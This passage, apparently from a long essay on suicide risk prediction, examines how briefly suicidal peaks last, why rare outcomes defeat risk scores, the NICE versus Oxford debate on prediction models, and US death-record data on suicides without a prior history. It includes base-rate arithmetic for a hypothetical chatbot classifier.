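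The hospital results are weaker evidence than they sound. At NorthShore, a health system near Chicago, emergency staff who used a short version of the checklist admitted 90.4% of patients with both ideation and the syndrome and discharged 93.5% of those with ideation alone. This shows that staff acted on the checklist, but not that the checklist was right. NorthShore also had no suicides after discharge in the 18 months after adopting it, compared with three before. If the two periods were equally long and the suicide rate had not changed, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three deaths fell in the earlier period.

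The criteria may also change. Galynker and colleagues suggest that entrapment plus three of the four symptom groups may work as well as all four, because people with only some of the symptoms were also at higher risk. *Surge in Suicide Prompts Call For Diagnostic Category*, in Psychiatric News, quotes Galynker as saying there is "probably more than one pathway to suicide", though he believed most suicides involved the syndrome's essential features.

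Triage software could look for signs of entrapment in messages even if the DSM gives entrapment no billing code. The more pressing question for its designers is how long they have to find those signs.

### How long the peaks last

The most detailed evidence so far comes from momentary assessment, in which people report their state by phone several times a day. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults for 42 days and collected 20,255 responses. Five times a day, participants rated their desire and their intent to kill themselves from 0 to 10. On up to four days a week, they also answered questions every ten minutes for an hour.

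For participants who seldom felt any intent, the researchers could time each episode directly. The median across 67 episodes in 26 people was about 50 minutes. Each measured length is an upper limit, because the person may have felt better before the next prompt arrived. However, the median is also biased downward, because the researchers left out episodes that were still going at bedtime and had ended by morning.

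For ratings that rose and fell more often, they used a model that sorts each rating into low (0 to 3), mild (4 to 7) or severe (8 to 10) and estimates how long people stay in each state before moving to another. The result depended heavily on how often they had asked:

| Responses used | Average stay in severe desire | Average stay in severe intent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, hours apart | 9.5 hours | 9.4 hours |
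| All prompts together | 3.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Prompts close together, mostly ten minutes apart | 1.4 hours | 1.2 hours |

If someone gives severe ratings at noon and at five, with none in between, the model will tend to treat the afternoon as one long episode, although the person may have felt much better at two. Asking more often reveals these dips, as well as people whom the ordinary prompts missed. Of the 31 participants who ever rated their intent at 8 or more, six did so only during the ten-minute bursts.

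The shortest estimates probably understate how long severe states last. In the model, someone who answers 8 and then 7 ten minutes later has left the severe state, even if nothing in them has changed. Coppersmith and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries between the three states are arbitrary. They estimate that elevated states last one to three hours on average overall, and the direct timings of episodes are consistent with this.

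Coppersmith and colleagues also fitted a two-variable version of the earlier equation, with one equation for desire and one for intent. A rise in desire tended to bring a rise in intent, with the strongest effect two to three hours later, but a rise in intent did not bring a rise in desire. Desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours, while intent helped predict later intent for only two to three. The researchers see the time between a rise in desire and a rise in intent as a possible opportunity to help.

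This fits fluid vulnerability theory well, but the equation assumes that people return to a baseline, so a good fit can't be evidence that they do. The raw ratings are better evidence. Fifty-nine of the 105 participants most often rated their desire to die at 0, even though all had reported active suicidal thoughts in the week before they joined. The other 46 usually gave a higher number, so baselines differ.

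The ratings contain no information about events. The equation treats any change in the ratings that the rest of the model could not explain as a random shock, whether it came from a phone call from an ex-partner, a bad night or a careless tap on the screen. The study is strong evidence that peaks are short, but it doesn't show what sets them off.

The short peaks are compatible with Galynker's figure of a week, since someone could have a bad week containing a dozen dangerous hours. Galynker told Psychiatric Times that the danger "comes and goes like a wave". A three-hour peak takes up about 0.4% of a 30-day month, so a monthly score such as REACH VET's could rank everyone correctly without showing a clinician which hours are dangerous.

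Entrapment, the syndrome's central criterion, also seems to affect suicidal thinking over short periods. Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, prompted 91 psychotherapy outpatients ten times a day for a week. When people felt more trapped than usual in their own state of mind, they reported more suicidal thinking at the next prompt, 30 to 120 minutes later. Feeling trapped by outside circumstances did not predict suicidal thinking at the next prompt, but weakly predicted it at the two after that. The effects were modest, and earlier suicidal thinking was a better predictor than either kind of entrapment. If the pattern holds up, feeling trapped by circumstances may take hours to lead to suicidal thinking, while feeling trapped in one's own state of mind may do so sooner. But the study used only one question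 for each kind of entrapment, and the two questions were quite alike.

### People who already had suicidal thoughts

The momentary studies are seriously limited as evidence about Paul. Coppersmith and colleagues recruited through online advertisements and accepted only people who had had active suicidal thoughts in the past week. Of the 8,035 people who completed the screening questionnaire, 105 were included in the final analysis. About two thirds had attempted suicide before, and the median participant had had suicidal thoughts on 1,825 days, or five years in total. The study therefore shows how an acute state rises and falls in people like Ines, who have been through many of them. A first crisis might rise more slowly or last longer. The study also didn't measure suicidal behaviour, so nobody knows whether people act during the short peaks.

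Wichelhaus and colleagues applied the opposite restriction, excluding anyone in an acute suicidal crisis at recruitment. Their participants had just started psychotherapy and all had a diagnosed mental disorder, so they too had a record.

To observe first crises as they happen, researchers would have to follow a very large number of people who feel fine. Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, came closer by recruiting 2,744 patients from the waiting rooms of six US military clinics, whatever their state of mind. Interviewers phoned them six and twelve months later. Fifty-two reported suicidal behaviour, including attempts that they or someone else had stopped, and gave dates for when their thoughts, plans and actions had begun.

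Bryan and colleagues tested the common assumption that people move from ideation to planning to action. Only 20 of the 52 described that sequence. Another 23 had thought about suicide without making a plan, and nine reported neither thoughts nor a plan beforehand. For 30 (58%), the thoughts or plans began on the same day as the behaviour or later, which the researchers call rapid intensification.

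They explain this with a model derived from fluid vulnerability theory. In the simple equation, risk rises in proportion to the shock, but their model has a low range and a high range of risk, separated by an unstable range where people spend little or no time. Someone near the edge of the low range can move to high risk without passing through the stages in between. In *Understanding suicidal pathways through the lens of a Dual-System Model of Suicidality*, Brüdern, Glaesmer and colleagues (2022) explain similar jumps by two ways of processing information. One is slow and deliberate and can produce a planned attempt. The other is a learned, impulsive pattern that acute stress can activate when a person's capacity for self-control is worn down.

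Some researchers think that sudden attempts are less sudden than they look. On their account, a person makes a plan during an earlier crisis, shelves it, and takes it up again quickly when the next one comes. Bryan and colleagues tested this by comparing people's histories, and the results are useful for judging history-based flags, because they set sudden crises beside slower ones:

| | Sudden (30 people) | Slower (22 people) |
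|---|---|---|
| Any earlier suicidal thoughts or behaviour | 70% | 77% |
| An earlier attempt, reported at the start of the study | 27% | 27% |

If shelved plans explained the sudden cases, people in the sudden group should have had more of a suicidal history than the others, and they didn't. Bryan and colleagues conclude that rapid intensification may not require any earlier experience of suicidal thoughts, but only seven of the 30 people in the sudden group said they had never had such thoughts. The table also counts against the claim that history-based flags miss sudden crises in particular, because a flag that relied on past attempts would have found about a quarter of each group.

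Groups of 30 and 22 people are too small to settle the question, and the true gap in the first row could be anywhere from zero to 30 points. The researchers had no follow-up data for 952 of the 2,744 patients, and the patients they did follow up had to recall, months later, the day a thought began. Hospital records might also contain much less about patients' pasts than the patients told researchers in this confidential study.

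Bryan and colleagues doubt that even monthly screening would catch most people who go straight from low risk to suicidal behaviour, because the whole escalation can happen between two appointments. For these people, they suggest prevention that is already in place before a crisis begins.

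## The case against sorting people by predicted risk

Some researchers have deeper doubts about screening than Bryan and colleagues do. They argue that suicide is too rare for any score to identify who will die, whether it is based on a patient's history or their current state, and that services should stop using predicted risk to decide who gets help.

### The argument before machine learning

In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), the psychologist Albert Rosen used suicide to illustrate a problem with predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, proposed a general standard that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. REACH VET fails that standard, since a program that flagged nobody would be right more often. But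 the standard is odd for medicine, because it treats a missed death and an unnecessary phone call as equally bad mistakes.

In a classic test of suicide prediction, the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny rated 4,800 men on their first psychiatric admission to a veterans' hospital in Houston, then followed them to see who killed themselves. His ratings covered most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. In *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), he reported that many items correlated with later suicide, but no single item, factor score or statistical formula could identify which men would kill themselves.

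Pokorny put 803 men in a high-risk group. Over five years 30 of them died by suicide, as did 37 of the 3,997 others (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017, *Pokorny's complaint*). The high-risk men were about four times as likely to die by suicide, but more than 96% of them did not, and most of the suicides were in the other group.

Pokorny gave up on prediction because he would have wrongly labelled hundreds of men. The missed cases bothered him less. He thought some were inevitable, because patients hide their plans and because their circumstances change. The second reason is close to the worry about sudden crises, but he wrote that he might "tolerate 50% false negatives" if there were no false positives.

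Among 1,906 patients with mood disorders, one model placed none of the 46 who died by suicide in its high-risk group. In 2016, the psychiatrist Matthew Large and colleagues pooled 37 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* and found no sign that risk assessment had improved over 40 years. About 95% of patients rated high-risk did not die by suicide, and about half of the suicides were among patients rated lower-risk.

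### What 53 machine-learning studies found

Machine learning was supposed to improve risk prediction. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies published since 2015, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. It counted only deaths and self-harm treated in hospital, and left out studies that relied on people's own reports.

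| Outcome and type of study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort studies | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort studies | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort studies | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The 82% figure is an outlier and is probably too high, because case-control studies are known to exaggerate accuracy. They start with people who have already harmed themselves and choose others to compare them with. Cohort studies follow a whole group forward, as a real system would have to, and in those the models missed more than half of the cases. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the old questionnaires and are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment.

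Part of the low sensitivity comes from the reviewers' choice of cut-off. When a study reported several, they used the one that flags the top 5%. A looser cut-off would have missed fewer people but flagged more people wrongly. The underlying studies were also poor. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 to be at low risk of bias, and they had to exclude another 48 that did not report enough data. The review is therefore good evidence about the models researchers have built so far, but weaker evidence about how well such models could perform.

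### Why one test can be right 0.1%, 17% or 66% of the time

Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the test. The likelihood ratio separates the two. It compares how often a test flags true cases with how often it flags everyone else:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Pokorny's method flagged 45% of the men who later died by suicide and 16% of those who did not, a ratio of about 2.7. Spittal and colleagues' pooled ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, all below the 10 they treat as the minimum for a clinically meaningful test.

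To apply the ratio, turn the base rate into odds, meaning cases against non-cases. A base rate of 2% is odds of 2 to 98. Then multiply:

odds after a flag = odds before it × likelihood ratio

With a ratio of 10, the sums for Spittal and colleagues' three example populations are:

| Outcome over one year | Base rate | Odds before | Odds after a flag | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
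| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 10 to 9,999 | 10 in 10,009, or 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 2 to 98 | 20 to 98 | 20 in 118, or 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 16 to 84 | 160 to 84 | 160 in 244, or 66% |

The last two rows describe the same kind of patient. The share of correct flags rises from 17% to 66% only because the outcome changes from death to any further self-harm.

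The ratio also shows that prediction has improved more than Pokorny's successors tend to admit. In a study of 53,769 US soldiers after psychiatric hospital care, the 5% whom a model ranked as riskiest accounted for just over half of the suicides in the next 12 months, which implies a ratio a little above 10, about four times Pokorny's. Nielssen and colleagues call the results "eerily familiar" because only 1.3% of the high-risk group died by suicide. That percentage doesn't reflect the improvement because suicide was only about a tenth as common over the soldiers' one-year follow-up as over Pokorny's five years.

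### Shorter windows make it harder

A clinician deciding whether someone can safely go home tonight needs a forecast for the next few days, and the base rate of self-harm is lower over shorter periods. After psychiatric hospital care, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. If a test had a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the reviewed models achieved, its positive predictions would be correct 58% of the time over a year and 30% over four weeks.

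Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, calculate how many false flags there would be for each correct one when predicting suicide among patients who have just left psychiatric hospital. If predictions were as accurate as Large and colleagues found, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, there would be about 77 false flags for each correct one over a year, 220 over a month, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a day.

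This is a serious problem for predicting sudden crises. The calculation assumes that a test is equally accurate over every time window, which may be unfair to methods that look at a person's present state. Someone who feels trapped and hasn't slept for three days may be in far more danger tonight than next spring. But for even one flag in ten to be right about the coming day, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 1,400. No method has come near that. Teismann and colleagues say that suicidal syndromes, like Galynker's, don't predict well enough for individual decisions either.

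In a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years, those who reported suicidal thoughts nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who reported none, but 99.7% of them did not die by suicide. That figure covers all four years, so it is of little use for judging the risk in the days just after someone answers a question about suicidal thoughts.

### The same arithmetic for a chatbot

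In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those users and correctly ignores 99% of the rest. Both figures are assumptions, and together they give a likelihood ratio of 90, about nine times the best pooled ratio in Spittal and colleagues' review. Among a million users:

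| | Explicit signs in chat | No explicit signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 12% of the flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the classifier would have to avoid flagging about 99.87% of the users without explicit signs. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a useful detection rate means tolerating some false positives.

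The classifier in this example detects statements in a chat, which is much easier than predicting a suicide attempt because the words are already on the page and a careful reader could check each flag the same day. A person it flags correctly might therefore never have attempted suicide, and a person it flags wrongly may still be at risk. If Paul asks only about finding a flat, he counts as one of the 988,515 people the classifier correctly ignored, whatever his risk of suicide.

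The 0.15% is also an automated estimate with errors of its own, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot. If the true share were 0.10%, about 8% of the flags in the example would be right, and if it were 0.30%, about 21% would be. The hypothetical classifier in the example would flag more than 1% of users, over seven times OpenAI's figure, which suggests that either OpenAI's system raises far fewer false alarms or the company corrected for them. OpenAI did not publish its method.

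### Care based on need

Nielssen and colleagues argue that even a fairly good risk score would be of little use for allocating care. If a clinic has an effective and harmless intervention for its high-risk patients, it has no good reason to withhold it from the low-risk group, where about half of the suicides occur. If the intervention is harmful or restrictive, like detention in hospital, the clinic can't justify imposing it on a high-risk group in which the vast majority would not die by suicide. Nielssen and colleagues would rather give every patient the basics, such as a safety plan in the emergency department, follow-up in the weeks after leaving hospital, and proper treatment for any psychiatric disorder.

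The argument against sorting is weakest when help is harmless but scarce. A clinic with 500 patients and 50 places in a therapy programme has to choose among them, and without a score it will use a waiting list or a clinician's impression. Clinicians' impressions have a poor record. Teismann and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which 70% of the patients who harmed themselves after inpatient treatment had been rated as not at risk by their own clinicians.

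England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment, agreed with the critics in its non-mandatory 2022 guideline *Self-harm*. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, the guideline says staff should not use risk tools, or sort patients into low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm or to decide who gets treatment and who can go home.

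Instead, a mental health professional should carry out a psychosocial assessment with everyone who has self-harmed. The aim is to build a relationship with the patient, work out together why they harmed themselves, and find out what care they need. Spittal and colleagues suggest covering the patient's history, things that could change (such as relationship problems or drinking), sources of support, and upcoming events (such as an anniversary or a court case). A good assessment would therefore pick up the kind of event that health-record models leave out, such as Paul's break-up, which would probably come up within minutes.

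But Paul has not harmed himself or contacted a clinic, so nobody is going to assess him. The alternative works for people who have already reached a service. A chatbot company can do something similar by offering a supportive reply and a crisis line number to anyone who seems distressed, but it can't have a professional interview a million users a week. If it wants people to review some conversations, it has to choose which. Crisis lines face the same choice whenever messages outnumber counsellors.

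Teismann and colleagues concede that a needs assessment doesn't tell staff when to act, or for whom. They describe another approach that may suit software better, which is to respond to the severity of what is already present: how intense and persistent the thoughts are, whether there is a plan, and whether things have escalated recently. Doctors likewise investigate chest pain because the danger is plausible and serious, without first having to show that a heart attack is likely. On this view, a person who tells a chatbot that they intend to end their life should get a response for that reason alone, regardless of how accurately their risk can be predicted.

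### The Oxford reply

Seena Fazel's group at Oxford, which builds suicide prediction models, thinks the critics are judging these models by the wrong measure. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024), Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a model should give a probability, and the clinician and patient should make the decision. A cut-off treats two people just either side of it as very different, and everyone above it as the same. They also want researchers to check calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 2% of the people with a predicted risk of 2% have the outcome.

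Their main point is that nobody can call a positive predictive value too low without knowing what the flag is for. If a flag leads to a phone call, one correct flag in 50 may be plenty, but if it leads to detention it is nowhere near enough. The measure they recommend, net benefit, builds this in. The clinician first chooses a threshold *t*, the lowest risk at which the intervention would be worthwhile, and then calculates:

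net benefit = true flags − false flags × t / (1 − t)

Someone who would offer a safety plan at a 1% risk accepts 99 unnecessary plans for each one that reaches a person who would otherwise die, so a false flag is given 1/99 of the weight of a true one. Researchers subtract the weighted number of false flags from the number of true flags. They usually divide the result by the number of patients and compare it with the results of treating everybody and treating nobody.

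The group's model OxSATS makes a good worked example. It estimates the risk of suicide in the 12 months after self-harm from 11 factors, including age, sex, substance misuse and past self-harm. According to HealthDay's *Assessment Tool Developed for Predicting Suicide Risk After Self-Harm*, the researchers tested it on 15,649 people, 178 of whom died by suicide within the year. At a 1% cut-off its sensitivity was 82% and its specificity 54%, which gives:

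| Policy | True flags | False flags | Net benefit at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those the model flags | 146 | 7,117 | 146 − 72 = 74 |
| Treat everyone | 178 | 15,471 | 178 − 156 = 22 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model does very badly by the critics' standards. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.8, worse than Pokorny's, and only 2% of its flags are correct. At this threshold, though, it still does better than both simple policies.

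The answer changes with the threshold, though. Treating everyone would reach 32 more of the people who died, but it would also add 8,354 unnecessary interventions, or about 261 for each of the 32. Treating everyone makes sense to anyone who finds that ratio acceptable. NICE's position looks reasonable for a needs assessment, which may also help people who were never going to die by suicide. The model looks better for a long course of therapy with few places. The calculation also assumes that the intervention does some good, which is a separate question.

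Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite a modelling study of US primary care, in which safety planning with follow-up calls would be cost-effective if as few as 0.8% of flags were followed by a suicide attempt, or 0.07% by a suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the figures were 1.7% and 0.2%. Spittal and colleagues reply that a programme can be cost-effective and still not help most of the people who go on to harm themselves, because they scored below the cut-off. That is a fair objection to a health service that helps only the people it flags, but a weaker one if flagged people get help on top of ordinary care.

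The Oxford researchers also object to how NICE reached its advice. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (2026), Seyedsalehi and Fazel point out that the evidence review included only two studies, both comparing how well different kinds of staff predicted repeat self-harm. Neither tested what happens to patients when a service adopts a tool. The committee relied mostly on its own experience, including for its fear that services would use low scores to turn people away. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that this danger is real, but say services also turn people away without scores and nobody has tested which is worse. They also criticise NHS England for extending the advice in 2025 to all mental health practitioners, and so to patients well beyond those the guideline was written for.

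Some of the group's own evidence weakens its case. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found that researchers had tested only 14 of them on outside data. They had checked calibration for 15 during development, and clinical usefulness, measured by net benefit, for seven. Every development study was at high risk of bias. Five models looked promising in outside tests: OxMIS, which the Oxford group built for people with severe mental illness, and the four outpatient models from Simon and colleagues' 2018 study. But in one outside test, Simon's models for suicide deaths overestimated risk two- to fourfold in the top 0.5% of visits, the ones a health system would be most likely to act on. Fazel helped to develop OxMIS and OxSATS, as the group declares.

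The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. In *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate that raising a 1% risk to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 99, which they don't expect any model to achieve. They see such tools as an addition to a clinical assessment and advise against using them alone to allocate care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) also warn against adopting models before anyone has tested them on new patients and measured their effect on care. They still disagree with NICE over whether clinicians should be allowed to see the predicted risk while assessing someone's needs.

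## How many crises come without a visible history

Suppose a model scores a million people from their records and flags 50,000 of them, or 5%. Suppose also that in an ordinary week, 20 in every 100,000 flagged people attempt suicide, compared with 1 in every 100,000 of the rest. These illustrative numbers give 10 attempts among the flagged people and 9.5 among the other 950,000, so flagged people account for about 51% of attempts.

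Now suppose that a bad event, such as a job loss, strikes 2% of each group that week, which is 1,000 flagged people and 19,000 unflagged people. How many of their attempts the flags cover depends on how the event combines with the risk people already had:

| | Weekly rate among flagged people struck | Their attempts | Weekly rate among unflagged people struck | Their attempts | Share of attempts covered by flags |
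|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event multiplies risk by ten | 200 per 100,000 | 2.0 | 10 per 100,000 | 1.9 | 51% |
| Event adds 9 per 100,000 | 29 per 100,000 | 0.29 | 10 per 100,000 | 1.9 | 13% |

The event has the same effect on unflagged people in both rows. The rows differ only in how much it affects people who were already vulnerable. Even the 13% overstates how well the flags identify people whose attempts the event causes, because 0.2 of the 0.29 attempts by flagged people would have happened that week anyway. Flagged people account for only 5% of the extra attempts the event causes, the same as their share of the population, so for those attempts the flags do no better than random selection.

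The earlier example of 10,000 break-ups assumed that a break-up multiplies existing risk, since it made a break-up ten times as dangerous for people with a record as for people without one. The stress-diathesis model and fluid vulnerability theory also suggest this, but neither gives the size of the effect. If the event multiplied risk by ten for flagged people and by only three for everyone else, the flags would cover 78% of the attempts. Coverage would also rise if bad events happened to flagged people more often, and doubling the rate would raise the 13% to 23%.

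Researchers can look for signs of either pattern among people who have attempted or died by suicide. If events multiply everyone's risk equally, people whose attempts follow an event should have about as much history as other people who attempt suicide. If events add the same amount to everyone's risk, people whose attempts follow an event should have far less history than the others (13% against 51% in the example above). The share of attempts that follow an event can also be compared between flagged and unflagged people. In the example, the event precedes about 17% of attempts in both groups if it multiplies risk. If it adds to risk, it precedes 17% of attempts by unflagged people but only 3% of attempts by flagged people.

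### Attempts that began the same day

The largest comparison of sudden and slower attempts comes from an emergency service in northern Japan. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015) covers people treated there after an attempt between 2002 and 2014. Psychiatrists could establish when the suicidal thoughts had begun for 2,274 of them, and for 1,358 (59.7%) it was the day of the attempt.

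| | Same day (1,358 people) | 2 to 7 days before (492) | More than a week before (424) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier suicidal behaviour, ever | 62.4% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| Earlier suicidal behaviour in the past year | 45.0% | 30.9% | 36.8% |
| Already in outpatient psychiatric treatment | 66.8% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| Mood disorder, such as depression | 29.5% | 42.7% | 53.5% |
| Had consulted nobody before the attempt | 69.4% | 60.4% | 50.5% |

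Some people whose crises came on suddenly still had a visible history. A model that relied on past attempts or contact with psychiatric services would have found the sudden cases more easily than the slow ones, while a model that relied mainly on depression would have found them less easily. A service that waited for people to ask for help would have missed more of the sudden cases, because about seven in ten of those people had told nobody.

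The psychiatrists could not date the onset of suicidal thoughts for another 544 people, 45% of whom had earlier suicidal behaviour. If all of them had been sudden cases, the share of the sudden group with earlier suicidal behaviour would drop from 62.4% to 57.5%, still above the 49% for the two slower groups combined. When Otsuka and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis and other factors, earlier suicidal behaviour no longer distinguished the sudden group. So a past attempt may not itself make the next crisis faster. That matters less for triage, because a flag can use a past attempt whether or not it explains the speed of the crisis.

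The result may not hold for deaths. Only 36 of the 2,274 people died, 16 of them in the same-day group. That group made up 60% of the attempts but 44% of the deaths, and 1.2% of its members died, compared with 3.3% of the slowest group.

The study is weaker on events. The psychiatrists scored each person's recent life events, such as a spouse's death or debts, on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The paper's results paragraph puts the highest average score in the group whose thoughts began two to seven days before, but its table and discussion put it in the slowest group. The statistical model agrees with the table, since higher scores went with slow onset and lower scores with same-day onset. (The text and table also disagree about diagnoses. The figures above are from the table, which fits the abstract.)

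If the table is right, sudden attempts tended to follow events that the scale rates as fairly minor. Otsuka and colleagues suggest that people in this group were so vulnerable that even mild stress could bring on suicidal thoughts, which would fit multiplication. But a fixed scale can't record how much a quarrel mattered to a particular person. Family or relationship problems were the recorded motive for 44% of the same-day group and 26% of the slowest group.

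German hospital data point in a similar direction. For *Identifying Distinguishable Clinical Profiles Between Single Suicide Attempters and Re-Attempters*, Lübbert, Bahlmann and colleagues (2021) interviewed 212 inpatients after a recent suicide attempt, the first for 99 of them. Acute stressful events were among the motives for 44.2% of those who had attempted before and 30.3% of those who had not. Interpersonal conflicts were a motive for around 60% of each group. If events simply added to standing risk, they should have been much more common among people making a first attempt. This is only a rough test, because 46.5% of the first-attempt group had already had psychiatric treatment and so had a record of some kind. People who have been through several crises may also be better at naming what set off the latest one.

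### What US death records show

Deaths are better covered in the United States, where the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, combines death certificates with coroners' and police reports. Fowler, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, cover 44,966 suicides in 2023. Investigators had recorded some of the circumstances for 38,329 of them. Among those people:

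- 50.3% had a diagnosed mental health problem
- 34.6% had a known history of suicidal thoughts or plans
- 31.3% had a crisis in the two weeks before they died, or were facing one in the next two weeks
- 22.3% were in treatment for a mental health or substance use problem
- 17.8% had a known past attempt

Men were less likely than women to have a visible history. Investigators knew of a past attempt for 14.5% of the men and 29.8% of the women, and of a diagnosed problem for 46.2% of the men and 65.5% of the women. Men accounted for 79% of the deaths, so health records describe the typical case least well.

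Fowler and colleagues don't report how often a recent crisis and a lack of diagnosis occurred together. An earlier CDC analysis does. Stone, Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Vital Signs*, compared people with and without a known mental health condition who died by suicide in 27 states in 2015. Leaving out people for whom no circumstances were recorded, and filling in the second row by subtraction, the numbers were:

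| | Known condition | No known condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis within two weeks, past or upcoming | 2,444 | 3,081 | 5,525 |
| No such crisis recorded | 6,963 | 6,276 | 13,239 |
| Total | 9,407 | 9,357 | 18,764 |

About one in six of these people (16%) had a recent or impending crisis and no known condition. This group is the closest match in the records to people like Paul. About twice as many (33%) had neither a known condition nor a recorded crisis. They may have been like the student who withdrew over a year and told nobody, or had a crisis that no relative knew about.

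In the table, 44% of people who died with a recorded crisis had a known condition, compared with 53% of those who died without a recorded crisis. The sudden cases were therefore less likely to have a visible history, but the gap was nine points, compared with 38 in the adding example. Investigators recorded a crisis for 32.9% of people with no known condition and 26.0% of people with one, so the odds of a recorded crisis were about 1.4 times as high in the first group.

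In the invented example, if the event multiplies risk by ten for unflagged people, a ratio of 1.4 implies that it multiplies risk by about seven for flagged people. The flags then cover about 43% of the attempts among people who experience the event, down from 51%. On this evidence, history-based flags miss event-related crises somewhat more often than other crises, but most of the crises they miss are unrelated to events. Applying death records to flags is only a loose approximation, because a known diagnosis is a much broader category than the top 5% of a risk ranking.

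The nine-point gap is uncertain too. The table leaves out 1,682 people with no known condition for whom investigators recorded no circumstances. The gap would be about two points if none of them had a recent crisis and about 19 if all of them did. Investigators also rely largely on what family and friends tell them. Relatives who know of no illness may search harder for an event that explains the death, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

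Problems with a partner were more common among people with no known condition than among those with a known one (30.2% against 24.1%), and so were recent criminal legal problems (10.7% against 6.2%). Job and money problems were slightly less common (15.6% against 16.8%). A flag based on diagnoses would therefore be more likely to miss someone in Paul's position than someone who had just lost a job.

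### Undiagnosed, undisclosed or absent

Stone and colleagues reported that 54% of the people who died had no known mental health condition. That includes the 1,682 people for whom nothing was recorded. Without them the figure is 49.9%, almost identical to the 49.7% for 2023. "No known condition" means that an observer did not find one, and the observer may have known very little about the person.

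A person with no visible history may have had an illness that no clinician diagnosed, or suicidal thoughts and past attempts that they never disclosed. In other cases there was nothing to find, as with Paul before this morning. Better diagnosis could help with the first group and a more private way of confiding might help with the second, but a history-based flag would miss the third however much work went into old records.

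The psychiatrist David Brent, quoted in Journal-News, argued that for people with no known mental health condition, the explanation is usually that "they were never diagnosed, not that they didn't have one". Stone and colleagues accept that some people had conditions that were unknown, undiagnosed or unreported, and note that studies based on longer interviews with relatives often find more mental illness. *Youth Suicide and Preceding Mental Health Diagnosis* found that 60% of 40,618 Americans aged 10 to 24 who died by suicide had no documented diagnosis. The figure was 57% for white people, 68% for Black people and 72% for American Indian or Alaska Native people. These differences may reflect who gets to see a clinician as much as who was ill.

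Coon, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Liabilities to Neuropsychiatric Conditions in Suicide Deaths With No Prior Suicidality*, used DNA to look for a difference between undiagnosed and absent illness. If people with no history had simply escaped diagnosis, their inherited risk of mental illness should be about the same as that of people with a history. The researchers compared 1,337 people who died by suicide in Utah without any recorded suicidal thoughts or behaviour with 1,432 who had such a record. For each person they calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of a very large number of genetic variants:

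score = sum over all variants of (copies the person carries × effect of that variant in earlier studies)

They set the scale so that a comparison group from the general population averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Score for | No earlier suicidality | Earlier suicidality |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 0.147 | 0.241 |
| Anxiety | 0.088 | 0.184 |
| Neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions) | 0.002 | 0.102 |
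| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 0.103 | 0.070 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the difference in the last row was not. On neuroticism, people with no recorded history were indistinguishable from the general population. Coon and colleagues conclude that this group had fewer diagnoses because its members had less underlying liability, not because they lacked access to care.

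The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A gap of a tenth of a standard deviation is tiny. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the recorded history would have the higher neuroticism score about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores explained less than 1% of the variation. The group with no recorded history also scored well above the general population for depression, so undiagnosed illness probably accounts for some of these deaths, and Brent and the geneticists could both be partly right.

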